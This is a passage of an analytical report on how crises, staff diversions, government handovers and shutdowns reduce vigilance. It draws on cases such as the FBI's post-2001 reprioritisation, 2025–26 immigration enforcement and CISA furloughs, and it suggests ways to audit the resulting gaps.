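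The Olympics have no bearing on how badly an earthquake's victims need help, so this is good evidence that one subject can displace another. It fits cases like India in 1962, when an outside power that might have helped was preoccupied. But the effect works through news coverage, and relief for a distant country is easy to neglect, whereas a warning about missiles reaches leaders whether or not it is on television. A crowded agenda also doesn't explain everything a government misses during a crisis. In 1956, for example, Washington's poor information from Budapest had more to do with a missing radio transmitter.

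Urgent work can displace a government's other preparations for a long time. Britain's Pandemic Flu Readiness Board did not meet for about a year from November 2018, while officials prepared for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union. We can't easily tell how much the missed meetings mattered when COVID-19 arrived, because the board might have achieved nothing even if it had met.

### Signs of narrowing

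An assessor with access to an organisation's diaries and correspondence can measure narrowing by comparing crisis weeks with the same organisation's ordinary weeks.

| Sign | What to count | Possible harmless reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled routine meetings | Share of scheduled meetings on other subjects that take place | Officials settled the business by email |
| Fewer sources | Separate offices, regions and outsiders whose reports reach leaders | Someone removed duplicates |
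| Decisions moved upward | Share of ordinary decisions that now need a senior signature | The stakes really are higher |
| Unanswered reports on other subjects | Share without a reply, and the median time to reply | The reports needed no reply |

Unanswered reports are the most informative, because they best indicate whether the organisation would respond to a warning. An assessor can also test this by sending a realistic but harmless report on a neglected subject and timing the reply. The organisation's leaders should approve the test beforehand, since a made-up warning during a real crisis could do damage.

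Leaders can measure how widely they spread their time by squaring each subject's share of meeting time, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. Eight subjects with equal time give 8. If one subject takes 65 percent and the other seven get 5 percent each, the result is about 2.3. The number is useful for comparing one week with another, but it doesn't show whether 5 percent is enough, since five minutes may be plenty for a subject on which nothing has changed.

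Outsiders can also see some of this narrowing of attention. Cancelled foreign visits and postponed summits are public, so an adversary may learn that leaders are preoccupied, but it still has to guess whether anyone else is keeping watch.

### Three ways to keep watching

A separate watch team is responsible for everything except the crisis. The classic argument for having one comes from aviation. In December 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 became absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light near Miami. Nobody noticed that the aircraft was descending, and 101 people died in the crash. Airlines now train crews to divide the work, so that one pilot keeps flying while another deals with the fault. This training is known as crew resource management, and *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) recommends its principles as a remedy for rigidity in emergencies generally.

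The experiment with the breast tumour also supports the idea, because radiologists with a broad task found what those with a narrow task missed. Neither example shows that a watch team would work in a government, where its members would also have to get a busy leader to listen. The team therefore needs a guaranteed way to reach someone who can act, and leaders need to avoid reassigning its members to the crisis. Two or three people may be enough if their job is to notice changes and call in specialists.

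When authority is delegated, people lower down can respond to a threat without waiting for a busy leader. Organisations often do the opposite. Quality Digest cites a survey of executives from the 2009 recession in which decision-making had become more centralised among top managers. Yet NBER's *Decentralization Helps Firms Cope with Downturns* describes research by Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues in which firms that had delegated more to plant managers did better during and just after the financial crisis. Those firms may have had better managers to begin with, and doing well in a recession depends more on local knowledge than on vigilance.

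How much to delegate depends on how familiar the threat is. Post, De Smet and colleagues ran simulated crises with 72 teams for *Participative or Directive Leadership Behaviors for Decision-Making in Crisis Management Teams?* (2022). Teams decided faster and more accurately under directive leadership in familiar emergencies, but in unfamiliar ones they were more accurate when the leader involved the members. This fits Staw and colleagues' distinction between familiar and new threats.

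Changing who makes decisions in mid-crisis can cause its own problems. In a study of 93 teams, *Asymmetry in structural adaptation* found that moving from delegated to centralised decisions was harder than moving the other way. An organisation that normally delegates may therefore lose more than it expects if its leaders suddenly take control. People must also be willing to use the authority they have. Driskell and Salas describe a flight-simulator study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during landing. A quarter of the flights crashed because the first officer did not take over.

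Regularly scheduled reviews of neglected risks are the remedy that takes the least staff time. A half-hour weekly meeting of ten people uses five working hours. The best evidence for working through a list under pressure comes from medicine. Alexander Arriaga and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated emergencies. The teams missed 6 percent of the essential steps with a checklist and 23 percent without one. Those checklists covered the emergency itself, so the study shows that a list can support memory under stress, but not that it widens attention to other subjects.

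Busy people cancel fixed reviews, as happened with the British pandemic board. A chair from outside the crisis team would have less reason to cancel. Because "nothing to report" can mean that nobody looked, the review also needs a question that requires a specific answer, such as what has changed on each subject since last week and who checked.

Training can support all three remedies. In a second experiment, Kamphuis studied 58 teams of Dutch officer cadets. Some teams first learned and discussed which member knew what. Threat made teams worse at coordinating and at monitoring one another's work only if they had not had this training. An organisation can train staff in a similar way before a crisis by having them practise with the people who would take over the watch.

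## Finding what goes unwatched when staff move to the main threat

A watch team or a weekly review can monitor a neglected subject, but that does little good if the people who would act on the findings are working on something else. Diversion means moving staff, money or attention from ordinary duties to a dominant threat. Crime tends to fall where police are added, so taking investigators away ought to make some offences easier to commit.

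How much easier an offence becomes depends on what the missing staff had been doing. If they had been catching offenders and nobody takes over their cases, each offence is more likely to succeed. If offenders notice, more of them may try. A manager who can choose will move the least useful people first, so losing a tenth of the staff may reduce protection by less than a tenth. But an emergency requires experienced people, whose absence most weakens the work they leave behind.

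### The FBI after 11 September 2001

In May 2002 the FBI made counterterrorism and counterintelligence its top two priorities and permanently moved more than 500 agents out of criminal investigation. *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization Efforts* (2005), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, measured what happened to the work they left. The table uses its figures. "Traditional crime" covers drugs, organised crime, violent crime, white-collar crime and civil rights.

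| | 2000 | 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent positions allotted to traditional crime | 6,896 | 5,753 | −17% |
| Agents actually working on it | 6,664 | 4,474 | −33% |
| Criminal cases opened | 62,782 | 34,451 | −45% |
| Criminal matters referred to federal prosecutors | 22,876 | 16,725 | −27% |

The FBI planned to take 1,143 positions from traditional crime, but the number of agents working on those crimes fell by 2,190. Field offices had orders to address every terrorism matter, so they kept borrowing agents from criminal work as needs arose. Anyone who looked only at the staffing plan would have missed nearly half of the diversion.

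The 45 percent fall in cases probably overstates the loss. The FBI referred 36 matters to prosecutors for every 100 cases it opened in 2000, and 49 for every 100 in 2004, which suggests that it dropped many small or weak cases first. But some prosecutors complained that the FBI had moved its experienced agents to counterterrorism and that the quality of its financial cases had suffered.

### Whether anyone else took over

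The drug programme bore most of the permanent cuts, about 550 positions according to GAO, Congress's auditor. The FBI chose it partly because the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) already led on drugs, as DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Internal Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization* explains. This was a sensible way to choose, but other agencies offset only about a third of the drop in the FBI's drug referrals to prosecutors. Between 2000 and 2004 the FBI's referrals fell by 1,593, while those from the DEA and the federal firearms agency rose by 558.

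Other federal agencies did not make up for the FBI's reduced work on bank fraud. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI referred 1,700 fewer bank fraud matters in 2004 than in 2000, and that the total from all federal agencies fell by 1,701. The decline was steepest for small cases. The number of agents on bank frauds under $100,000 dropped from 111 to 20, and seven field offices that had opened 490 such cases in 2000 opened 44 in 2004. The FBI had set minimum losses for taking a case, and several local police officials who knew the limits often didn't ask for help with smaller cases. A fraudster who learned of the limits could have kept losses below them.

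A former FBI agent writing in City Journal recalls that the bureau survived the changes because other agencies stepped in. The Inspector General's survey of state and local police seems to support this. Only 9 percent of responses reported harm to the agencies' white-collar investigations, while 61 percent reported no effect and 11 percent a benefit. But the survey covered the agencies' own work, so a police department that ignored the frauds the FBI had dropped would also report no effect. In interviews, local officials said that many bank frauds were going unaddressed.

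### Whether fraud rose

These figures all measure enforcement. Finding out whether offenders took advantage requires a measure of offending and a comparison between places that lost more protection and places that lost less. Nguyen (2021), in *The Effectiveness of White‐Collar Crime Enforcement*, made such a comparison across the areas that FBI field offices cover.

The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in less affected areas from the change in more affected ones. If, hypothetically, fraud rose by 30 percent where the local office shifted heavily to counterterrorism and by 20 percent elsewhere, the estimated effect of the shift would be 10 percentage points. Nguyen measured each area's exposure to the shift by the size of its Muslim population, reasoning that the FBI's new counterterrorism work was concentrated where that population was larger.

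Compared with before, offices that shifted their focus referred significantly fewer white-collar cases than the others. Their areas also had a significantly greater increase in wire fraud, illegal insider trading and fraud within financial institutions. This is the best evidence that diversion after 2001 encouraged crime as well as reducing referrals. Because the finding is about relative change, it does not show how much of the country's fraud the diversion caused. If some fraudsters moved from well-policed areas to neglected ones, the comparison would count them twice, as a fall in one area and a rise in the other.

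The main assumption is that fraud would otherwise have followed the same path in both sets of areas. Large Muslim populations tend to be in big cities, which also have more banks and traders. If fraud would have grown faster in big cities after 2001 anyway, for example because of the housing boom, the estimate of the FBI's effect would wrongly include that extra growth.

The population measure is also only a rough guide to staffing changes at individual offices. New York has one of the largest Muslim populations in the country, yet its FBI office went from 120 agents on financial crime in 2000 to 125 in 2004. The Phoenix office went from 28 to 14 over the same period. Nguyen's result can still hold on average, but an assessor who knows the actual staff hours should use those instead of population.

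If the fraud figures depended partly on the FBI's own detective work, they would undercount fraud in neglected areas, so the true increase there would be larger than the measured one.

Two other studies by the same economist help show when an emergency weakens ordinary duties. Nguyen and Quoc Nguyen found that insider trading at nearby companies increased after the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, closed local offices. But Nguyen, Grace Fan and Xi Wu found that after a major hurricane, the affected regional offices of the environmental regulator made longer and more frequent inspections of sites the storm had missed, and those sites released fewer toxic chemicals. The hurricane seems to have made regulators take the risks at other sites more seriously, whereas the 2001 attacks gave nobody a similar reason to worry about bank fraud.

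Ryder makes the strongest claim about the FBI's shift, that it had a "catastrophic impact" on the bureau's ability to tackle the mortgage fraud associated with the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The staffing figures give this only limited support. Most mortgages were for more than $100,000, and the number of agents working on bank frauds of that size fell by 15 percent, from 287 to 243. The FBI also saw the problem, and the head of its criminal division warned publicly in 2004 that mortgage fraud could become an epidemic. The bureau may have had too few agents to respond when the fraud grew, but lax lending would have produced a great deal of fraud even if no agents had been moved.

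White-collar crime remained neglected after the emergency had passed. TRAC's *Slump in FBI White Collar Crime Prosecutions* (2013), from a research centre at Syracuse University, estimated that in 2013 white-collar prosecutions recommended by the FBI would be 45 percent below their level ten years earlier. The bureau had grown from 11,097 agents in 2001 to 13,812 in 2012, so it did not lack people overall. The comparison starts after the 2002 transfers, so this decline was in addition to the initial drop.

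### Immigration enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration sent agents from across the federal government to help arrest immigrants. This took staff from other duties, as responding to an attack does, although the move reflected a political priority rather than an attack.

Published figures on FBI staff assigned to immigration look inconsistent because they measure different things. The Intercept's *FBI Redirected a Quarter of Staff to Target Immigrants Under Trump’s Deportation* (2026) describes FBI records showing 279 employees on immigration matters before the January 2025 inauguration and more than 6,500 that September. In all, 9,161 of the bureau's 38,000 staff worked on immigration at some point in that period. The Washington Post's *A quarter of FBI agents are assigned to immigration enforcement, per FBI* reports data obtained by Senator Mark Warner that cover only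 agents. About 3,000 of 13,000 agents were assigned to immigration, and more than 40 percent were in the largest field offices.

Warner's figure includes only agents who spent at least half their hours on immigration, according to The Independent. The loss is therefore equivalent to at least 1,500 full-time agents, or about 12 percent. The larger figure of 6,500 includes anyone who spent at least an hour a day on immigration, an immigration policy expert told The Intercept, which might amount to only about 800 full-time staff. A letter from Senator Duckworth gives a government-wide figure of nearly 17,000 employees, including 14,500 law enforcement officers.

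Some accounts name the units that lost people. The Marshall Project (2025) reports that the FBI told its agents in May 2025 to scale back white-collar investigations. In Baltimore, about ten agents on a domestic terrorism squad had to leave a case against a violent extremist group to work full-time on immigration.

The best-documented effects are at Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the branch of the immigration agency ICE that pursues smugglers and criminal organisations. Alvarez's *Fentanyl investigations and seizures dropped during Trump’s immigration crackdown, federal watchdog says* summarises an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. In the 2025 fiscal year, HSI spent 31 percent fewer hours on fentanyl than the year before, opened 24 percent fewer fentanyl investigations and seized 39 percent less of the drug. One office spent about 99 percent of its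 time on immigration.

The fall in hours measures diversion directly, but seizures may have fallen because there was less fentanyl to seize. ABC7 Chicago's *DHS report finds immigration enforcement shift coincided with decline in fentanyl investigations* (2026) notes that seizures by the border agency fell even further, by 45 percent. American overdose deaths had also dropped by about a quarter in 2024, before the agents moved. However, Alvarez quotes the auditors as saying that the DEA reported several record seizures in 2025. The evidence therefore shows that HSI put less effort into looking for fentanyl, but not that more of it got through.

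Other duties may have lost even more hours than fentanyl work. According to News From The States, fentanyl work lost more than 250,000 hours while immigration work gained over 1.7 million. Even if every lost fentanyl hour went to immigration, most of the increase must have come from other duties, overtime or new staff. Weapons work is one place to look, since HSI's weapons seizures fell by 73 percent, from nearly 41,400 to fewer than 11,200, according to internal figures reported in The Latin Times.

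*Criminal Investigation’s Support of Other Federal Agency Task Forces Had a Quantifiable* (2026), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found that diverting special agents to other work had no notable impact on the number of investigations the IRS's criminal branch started. Between May 2025 and March 2026, special agents spent 353,106 hours on immigration and on policing in Washington and Memphis. That is the work of about 170 agents, or 8 percent of the branch, and would have been enough for about 313 tax investigations.

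Opening a case takes less work than finishing one, so the loss may appear later as slower or abandoned investigations. *Feds' White Collar Crime Enforcement 'Retreat' Raises Alarms* (Bantz, 2026) reports that investigations of tax schemes fell by 63 percent in 2025. The two findings conflict if both describe the branch's whole workload, but both can be right if "tax schemes" is one category among many.

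There is still no public measure of the damage to cyber, counterterrorism and counterintelligence work. *As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind* (Lucas, 2026) attributes understaffing in these areas to the focus on immigration and violent crime. This is evidence of weaker protection, but it doesn't show that spying has increased. Other warnings are predictions, such as a former ICE chief of staff's remark, quoted in The Marshall Project, that it was "a good time to be an American-born criminal."

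Officials dispute that the moves did harm. The FBI told The Intercept that it continuously reassesses its resources and that "we surge resources based on needs." Its Chicago office said that lending terrorism task force staff to immigration arrests had not affected its goal of preventing terrorism. The Department of Homeland Security pointed to a new action plan on fentanyl, and ICE accepted all four of the auditors' recommendations, including a staffing review due by the end of June 2027. Not every agency lost staff. Newhouse (2026), in *Postal inspectors aren’t being pulled away from mail crime investigations for immigration*, reports that a watchdog found no effect on postal white-collar investigations, which makes postal inspectors a useful comparison group for studying fraud in these years.

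Managers can reverse a diversion when another threat rises, at least for a while. In June 2025, just after the United States bombed Iran, the FBI discussed returning at least a couple of thousand agents to cyber and counterterrorism work, according to Faulders, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *FBI plans to shift agents from immigration enforcement to counterterrorism*. But the bureau had over 5,700 staff on immigration in May and more than 6,500 in September, so either few went back or others soon replaced them. (Job cuts, such as those at CISA, are harder to undo, because the people have left the government.)

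### Tax checks in Britain during the pandemic

Unlike the American agencies, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, regularly estimates how much tax goes unpaid. In 2020 it moved some compliance staff to run COVID-19 support payments and opened fewer inquiries while businesses were struggling. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, reviewed the results in *Managing tax compliance following the pandemic* (2022).

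The revenue that the authority credits to its compliance work fell 18 percent, from £36.9 billion in 2019–20 to £30.4 billion in 2020–21. It was £30.8 billion the following year, even though total tax receipts were well above their pre-pandemic level. But the first estimates of the "tax gap", the share of tax due that goes unpaid, stayed at around 5 percent throughout. The authority bases part of this estimate on checks of randomly chosen taxpayers, so it does not depend only on how many suspects the authority pursues.

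Evasion may have changed little, since employers deduct most people's income tax before paying them. But the tax gap also includes honest mistakes, and the authority often revises it years later. An error of half a percentage point is worth more than £3 billion, enough to hide a large increase in deliberate evasion. Compliance revenue was also unusually high in the starting year, which makes the drop look bigger.

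### Auditing a diversion

Recorded cases are a poor guide to offending because they depend on two things:

recorded cases = offences × share of offences detected

Suppose there are 1,000 frauds a year and investigators detect 40 percent of them, so they record 400 cases. Then a third of the investigators leave. The detection rate falls to 25 percent, and fraud rises by a fifth to 1,200 because offenders notice. Investigators now record 300 cases. On paper fraud is down 25 percent, although there is 20 percent more of it and the number of undetected frauds has grown from 600 to 900. (All the numbers are invented.)

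An independent measure of offending can reveal a fall in detection. If bank losses show that fraud has risen to 1.2 times its old level while recorded cases have fallen to 0.75 times theirs, the detection rate has fallen to about 0.63 times its old level (0.75 ÷ 1.2). The researchers at Syracuse similarly warned that a later fall in federal white-collar prosecutions did not necessarily mean less crime, according to The National Law Review's *Federal White Collar Crime Prosecutions at 20-Year Low*.

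An audit starts by listing the duties that lost staff. It measures the loss in hours worked, because staff can be lent to other work while their positions on the chart stay the same, as FBI agents were. A transfer does not always weaken the duty that staff leave. The Israeli companies that left the Gaza border in October 2023, for example, may have been a reserve and not part of the regular guard. For each duty on the list, the auditor then checks whether another agency has actually increased its work, and looks for an indicator of offending that would not change just because investigators had left.

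| Duty | Figure that falls with staffing | More independent indicator | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank fraud | Cases opened | Losses that banks record | Banks may notice fraud late |
| Insider trading | Prosecutions | Unusual trading before company announcements | Some of it is rumour or luck |
| Fentanyl trafficking | Seizures | Overdose deaths, street prices and purity | Treatment and demand affect them too |
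| Tax evasion | Investigations started | Audits of random taxpayers | Results take years |
| Foreign spying | Arrests | None that is reliable | Successful spies leave few traces |

Staff transfers affect different figures at different times. New cases can fall within weeks, while convictions may hold steady for a year or more because they come from old investigations. The tax agency's criminal branch had a conviction rate of 89 percent in the 2025 fiscal year, but this is weak evidence about the effect of transfers that began that May. Offending should rise last, once offenders have seen that investigators are turning cases away. Diverting staff cannot have started an increase that began before they left, but it becomes a much better explanation if offending rose afterwards, and rose most where the most hours were lost.

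An agency can't wait for such a pattern when the threat is foreign spying, because there may never be a visible one. It can still send a depleted unit a test report, as it would to check for narrowed attention, and see whether the unit responds. If there is no reliable indicator and no other agency can take over, the safest course is to set a minimum number of experienced staff whom managers may not lend to the main threat.

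## Covering government handovers, shutdowns and furloughs

A new American president takes office on 20 January, and federal funding runs out on a date that Congress sets in law. Like public holidays, these dates are known ahead of time, so an adversary can plan for them and a defender can arrange cover. But a handover can leave senior posts empty for months, and nobody knows in advance whether a funding deadline will lead to a shutdown or how long it will last.

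### The transition of 2000–2001

A dispute over the Florida vote delayed the result of the November 2000 presidential election for 36 days. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, concluded in its 2004 report that the delay had halved the normal transition and made it harder for George W. Bush's team to recruit senior officials and get them cleared and confirmed. Deputy cabinet officers were not in place until spring, and some officials below them were still waiting for Senate confirmation in the summer. Robert Mueller became FBI director a week before the attacks.

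The September 11 attackers' timetable had little to do with the presidential handover or the empty offices it left in Washington. Osama bin Laden approved the plot by early 1999, and two of the hijackers entered the United States in January 2000, ten months before the election. According to the 9/11 Commission, bin Laden later pressed for an attack in May 2001, seven months after al-Qaeda bombed the destroyer USS *Cole*, and then for one in June or July, when the Israeli prime minister was due at the White House. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who organised the plot, resisted because the teams were not ready. Mohamed Atta, the lead hijacker, wanted to wait until Congress was back in session in September.

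The late appointments could still have weakened the defence, even if the attackers were not counting on them. They probably did little harm to detection. George Tenet at the CIA and Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, had both stayed on from the Clinton administration, and the new president received warnings about al-Qaeda. The CIA's failure to tell the FBI about two of the future hijackers began a year before the handover. The late appointments are more likely to have slowed policy. On 25 January 2001, Clarke asked for a cabinet-level meeting on al-Qaeda, which did not take place until 4 September. A full team might have met sooner, or it might have given al-Qaeda the same low priority.

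Two of five well-known attacks on American targets between 1993 and 2001 came in a new president's first year. They were the bombing of the World Trade Center on 26 February 1993, five weeks after Bill Clinton took office, and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The other three, in Saudi Arabia in 1996, in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 and on the *Cole* in 2000, came later in a presidency. This pattern could be chance, so it is weak evidence that terrorists aim at new presidents. New presidents' first years made up six of the 36 years from 1989 to 2024. If each of the five attacks had a one in six chance of falling in such a year, two or more would do so about 20 percent of the time.

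In Britain, an attack followed a handover more closely. Gordon Brown became prime minister on 27 June 2007. Two days later, two men left car bombs in London, and the day after that they drove a burning jeep into Glasgow airport. Tony Blair had announced the handover date seven weeks before it took place, so the attackers could have planned for it. There is no public evidence that they did, and Bilal Abdulla, the surviving attacker, said at his trial that the war in Iraq had motivated him.

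### New leaders as targets

In October 2008 Joe Biden predicted that the world would test Barack Obama within six months of his taking office. The best-known study of whether new leaders attract such tests is *Attracting Trouble* (2001), in which the political scientists Christopher Gelpi and Joseph Grieco asked why democracies seem to attract more military challenges than dictatorships. Using data from 1918 to 1992, they found that challengers were more likely to pick a state whose leader had not been in office long. Democracies change leaders often, which could explain much of the difference. Gelpi and Grieco reason that challengers expect inexperienced leaders to make concessions.

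Long-serving leaders may be safer for a reason other than experience. A leader who is challenged and loses may fall from power, so those who last ten years are partly the ones nobody challenged. Comparing them with newcomers would then make experience look more protective than it is.

Later work disagrees about why new leaders might face challenges. Scott Wolford's *The Turnover Trap* (2007) presents a mathematical model in which opponents don't know how resolute a new leader is. The leader has a reason to stand firm early to build a reputation, and this can lead to conflict even if nobody expected an easy victory. William Spaniel and Bradley Smith (2015) found that governments were more likely to impose economic sanctions on leaders who had recently come to power, which is evidence that uncertainty plays a role. In these accounts the new leader may be fully alert, so a higher rate of challenges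 would not by itself be evidence of reduced vigilance.

The studies also measure a leader's time in office, usually in years, whereas the gap in 2001 came from vacancies among officials several levels below the leader. A better test of distraction would compare leaders who were equally new to office, looking at attempts in months when many security posts were empty and in months when few were.

### Who goes home in a shutdown

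The Congressional Research Service's *Lapses in DHS Appropriations* (2026) explains how officials divide staff when funding lapses. "Exempt" staff keep working and getting paid because their salaries come from money that has not run out, such as fees. The law also allows "excepted" staff to work, mainly to protect life and property, but they are paid later. The rest are furloughed and stay at home.

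The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) furloughs few of its staff in a shutdown, because most are law enforcement officers or others whose work counts as urgent. Its September 2025 plan called for furloughing 8.4 percent. CISA, its cybersecurity agency, furloughed about 60 percent in 2026, more than any other operational part of the department. Gottumukkala (2026), then CISA's acting director, explained in *Potential DHS Shutdown Impacts* that most of the agency's work is prevention, which is hard to tie to an imminent threat.

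| Funding lapse | Days | CISA staff kept at work |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 – January 2019 | 34 | About 57% |
| October – November 2025 | 43 | 889 of 2,540 (35%), as planned |
| February – April 2026 | 76 | 888 of 2,341 (38%), as planned |

The 2019 share comes from ASIS International (2019), which reported that 43 percent of CISA's workforce was on furlough. The 2025 figures come from Cybersecurity Dive. Between the last two rows, the share at work rises but the number does not, because the agency had shrunk. According to CyberScoop, a 2023 plan would have kept 960 of 3,117 employees at work. DHS also went unfunded for three days at the start of February 2026.

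### What stopped and what carried on

CISA kept its round-the-clock operations centre open in 2026 and continued to respond to imminent threats and share urgent information about flaws. It stopped planning strategy and writing new guidance, and it delayed security assessments, training and exercises. In a letter, Senator Grassley repeated the acting director's warning that the agency could not proactively scan for vulnerabilities. Nick Andersen, who had replaced Gottumukkala by March, testified alongside McNeill, the head of airport security, that CISA had also cancelled seven public meetings on a rule that will make companies report cyberattacks (McNeill, 2026, *Funding Lapse and Security Gaps*).

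The two directors' testimonies give a rough measure of the urgent work. Gottumukkala said on 11 February that since President Trump took office CISA had added 257 software flaws to its list of those already under attack, or about two every three days. Andersen put the figure at 292 on 25 March. CISA had therefore added 35 in six weeks, nearly all of them during the shutdown, compared with the 28 expected at the earlier pace. The number also depends on how many flaws attackers are using, but CISA continued this work during the shutdown.

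CISA could also still issue emergency orders. In October 2025, two weeks into that year's shutdown, it ordered federal agencies to secure equipment made by F5, a company whose devices manage network traffic. CISA (2019) issued its first emergency directive on 22 January 2019, a month into an earlier shutdown, because attackers were altering the internet's address system so that people trying to reach a site passed through the attackers' computers. According to ASIS International, agencies struggled to carry out that directive because so many of their employees and contractors were on furlough or working unpaid.

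Routine maintenance also suffered. Websites use security certificates to prove that they are genuine and to encrypt what visitors send, and someone has to renew them every year or two. On 10 January 2019 the internet company Netcraft reported that dozens on government sites had expired, including some at NASA and the Justice Department, according to FCW's *Dot-gov site security erodes during shutdown* (2019). SecurityWeek puts the count at more than 80 at first and more than 130 by the 26th day. An expired certificate can make a site unreachable or let an attacker intercept its traffic. Some certificates expire through carelessness in normal times, and Netcraft's totals don't show how many would have expired anyway. But the count grew by several a day, so a long shutdown is worse than a short one for every agency without automatic renewal.

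A separate legal gap opened on the night the 2025 shutdown began, when the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired on 30 September. The law had protected companies that shared information about threats. Inside Privacy lists its protections as limits on lawsuits, exemption from public records requests and preservation of legal privilege. Companies could still share information after the law expired, but at their own legal risk. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reports that Congress revived the law on 12 November, but only until the end of January. Measuring the damage would require counts of the reports companies sent before, during and after the gap.

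### Whether attacks rose

CISA's directors have been sure that shutdowns help adversaries. Gottumukkala said that delayed directives would be "a boon to our adversaries", and Andersen repeated the phrase six weeks later. Both also said that hostile states and criminals were intensifying their efforts, but neither compared attacks during a shutdown with attacks at other times. Techdirt's *Government Shutdown Means Government Website Security Certs Aren't Being Renewed* claimed in 2019 that scammers were more active because nobody was investigating, but gave no figures. It also reported that the Federal Trade Commission had closed its online complaints page, so the official count could have fallen even if scams rose.

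There is therefore no good evidence of a rise, and the known cases do not provide any. The security company FireEye traced the hijacking campaign behind the 2019 directive to January 2017. F5 found its intruders in August 2025, before the shutdown began. The Congressional Budget Office confirmed in November 2025, in the shutdown's sixth week, that hackers had broken in, but the break-in could have happened earlier.

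DHS was without funding on 122 of the 212 days from 1 October 2025 to 30 April 2026, so an attack on a random day in that period had a 58 percent chance of coinciding with a shutdown. The war with Iran also makes it harder to link attacks in spring 2026 to the shutdown, since it gave Iranian hackers a separate motive.

In theory, a patient state could wait for a shutdown. Four funding lapses have lasted more than two weeks since October 2013, or about 0.3 a year. Under the waiting rule given earlier for wars, an adversary that can keep a plan ready for ten years would need a shutdown to raise its chance of success by about a third to justify waiting. A group that expects to last only a year would need its chance to more than quadruple. A published deadline helps less than it seems, because Congress often passes a short extension at the last minute and can end a shutdown on any day.

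### Resignations and backlogs

Some of the harm from a shutdown comes after people return to work. Ha McNeill, who was running the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), testified that about 1,110 airport screeners left during the 43-day shutdown of 2025, 25 percent more than in the same weeks of 2024. The shutdown may therefore account for about 220 of those departures. Another 460 screeners had left by 24 March 2026, about 12 a day, compared with 21 a day in autumn 2024, when there was no shutdown. Either fewer screeners leave in spring or the two counts use different definitions.

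Absences are a clearer sign of strain. The share of screeners calling in absent rose from 4 percent before the February shutdown to 11 percent, and passed 40 percent at several airports. Waits of more than four and a half hours suggest that screeners let queues grow instead of skipping checks, though only detection rates could confirm this. Replacements need four to six months of training, so a screener who resigned in March left a gap well into summer.

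Fewer people left CISA, but their skills were scarcer. MeriTalk quotes Andersen as saying that six highly technical specialists, from teams such as the one that hunts for intruders, had resigned on a single day. Furloughed staff came back in April, but Andersen told Congress that resources were still "more limited than I would like", according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA resources ‘more limited than I would like’ amid shutdown* (2026). The agency had money only for salaries, and much of its preparatory work and outreach was still not allowed.

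Backlogs can last long after a shutdown ends. The Coast Guard stopped issuing credentials to merchant sailors, and by late March it had about 15,000 applications waiting, with 350 more arriving each day. If its staff could later process 10 percent more applications than arrived each day (an invented figure), clearing the backlog would take about 430 days. Delays in sailors' credentials are mostly an economic matter, but postponed security assessments pile up in the same way.

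### CISA's lasting losses

CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025, 2,540 that May and 2,389 in March 2026, according to MeriTalk. Layoffs and voluntary departures under the Trump administration caused more than four-fifths of the decline before the first of the recent shutdowns. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that those who left included members of the red teams, which simulate attacks to find weaknesses.

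A loss of this kind may make attacks easier, but it isn't a window of reduced vigilance, because after almost two years a smaller CISA has become normal. An adversary has no reason to wait for it and no date on which to expect it to end. The 2026 shutdown added to the earlier cuts by reducing the staff at work from 2,341 to 888, about 27% of the 3,300 CISA had in January 2025. Without those cuts, a furlough of the same proportion would have left about 1,250 people at work.

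Officials do not always distinguish staff lost during a shutdown from longer-term cuts. In May 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, blamed turnover during the shutdown for CISA being "down 1,100 people", according to the Washington Examiner's *Mullin warns of challenges with DHS restart after thousands quit during shutdown* (2026). On that account, CISA would have lost almost half its staff in 11 weeks. The number fits much better as the total lost since January 2025, which would leave about 2,200 people, some 190 fewer than in March. The government had also used the October 2025 shutdown to make permanent cuts. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Shutdown Layoffs Hit Homeland’s Cybersecurity Agency* (2025) describes layoffs at CISA in the second week of that shutdown, which a DHS spokeswoman defended as "getting CISA back on mission" after years of "censorship, branding and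 electioneering".

The department now wants to hire. In June Mullin promised to refill about 600 jobs and called CISA "about half-staffed from what we need to be", according to Smalley (2026), in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*. By 9 September about 250 recruits had been chosen but were waiting for security clearances. However, the president's 2027 budget proposal would cut CISA's funding by another $700 million, which could require 900 more layoffs, according to Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*.

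New staff will not immediately be able to do everything their predecessors did. Before the November 2026 elections, some state officials said that renewed help from CISA had come too late for their preparations and that the cuts had weakened working relationships (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep*). In August, Democratic members of Congress asked GAO, the congressional auditor, to study the cuts because little is known about their effect (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). CISA is also assessing its own capabilities through a year of reviews set out in its October strategy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

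### Choosing a remedy

For handovers, the 9/11 Commission recommended starting security clearances earlier, and a 2004 law lets presidential candidates submit names for clearance before the election. This is inexpensive and directly addresses one cause of late appointments, but it only works if candidates use it. In 2024, Donald Trump's team did not sign the agreement that allowed background checks to begin until 3 December, four weeks after the vote. Earlier clearances also don't speed up nominations or Senate confirmation. A 2022 law more directly addresses the kind of transition delay that followed the disputed 2000 election, by giving both candidates access to transition help if neither has conceded within five days of the vote.

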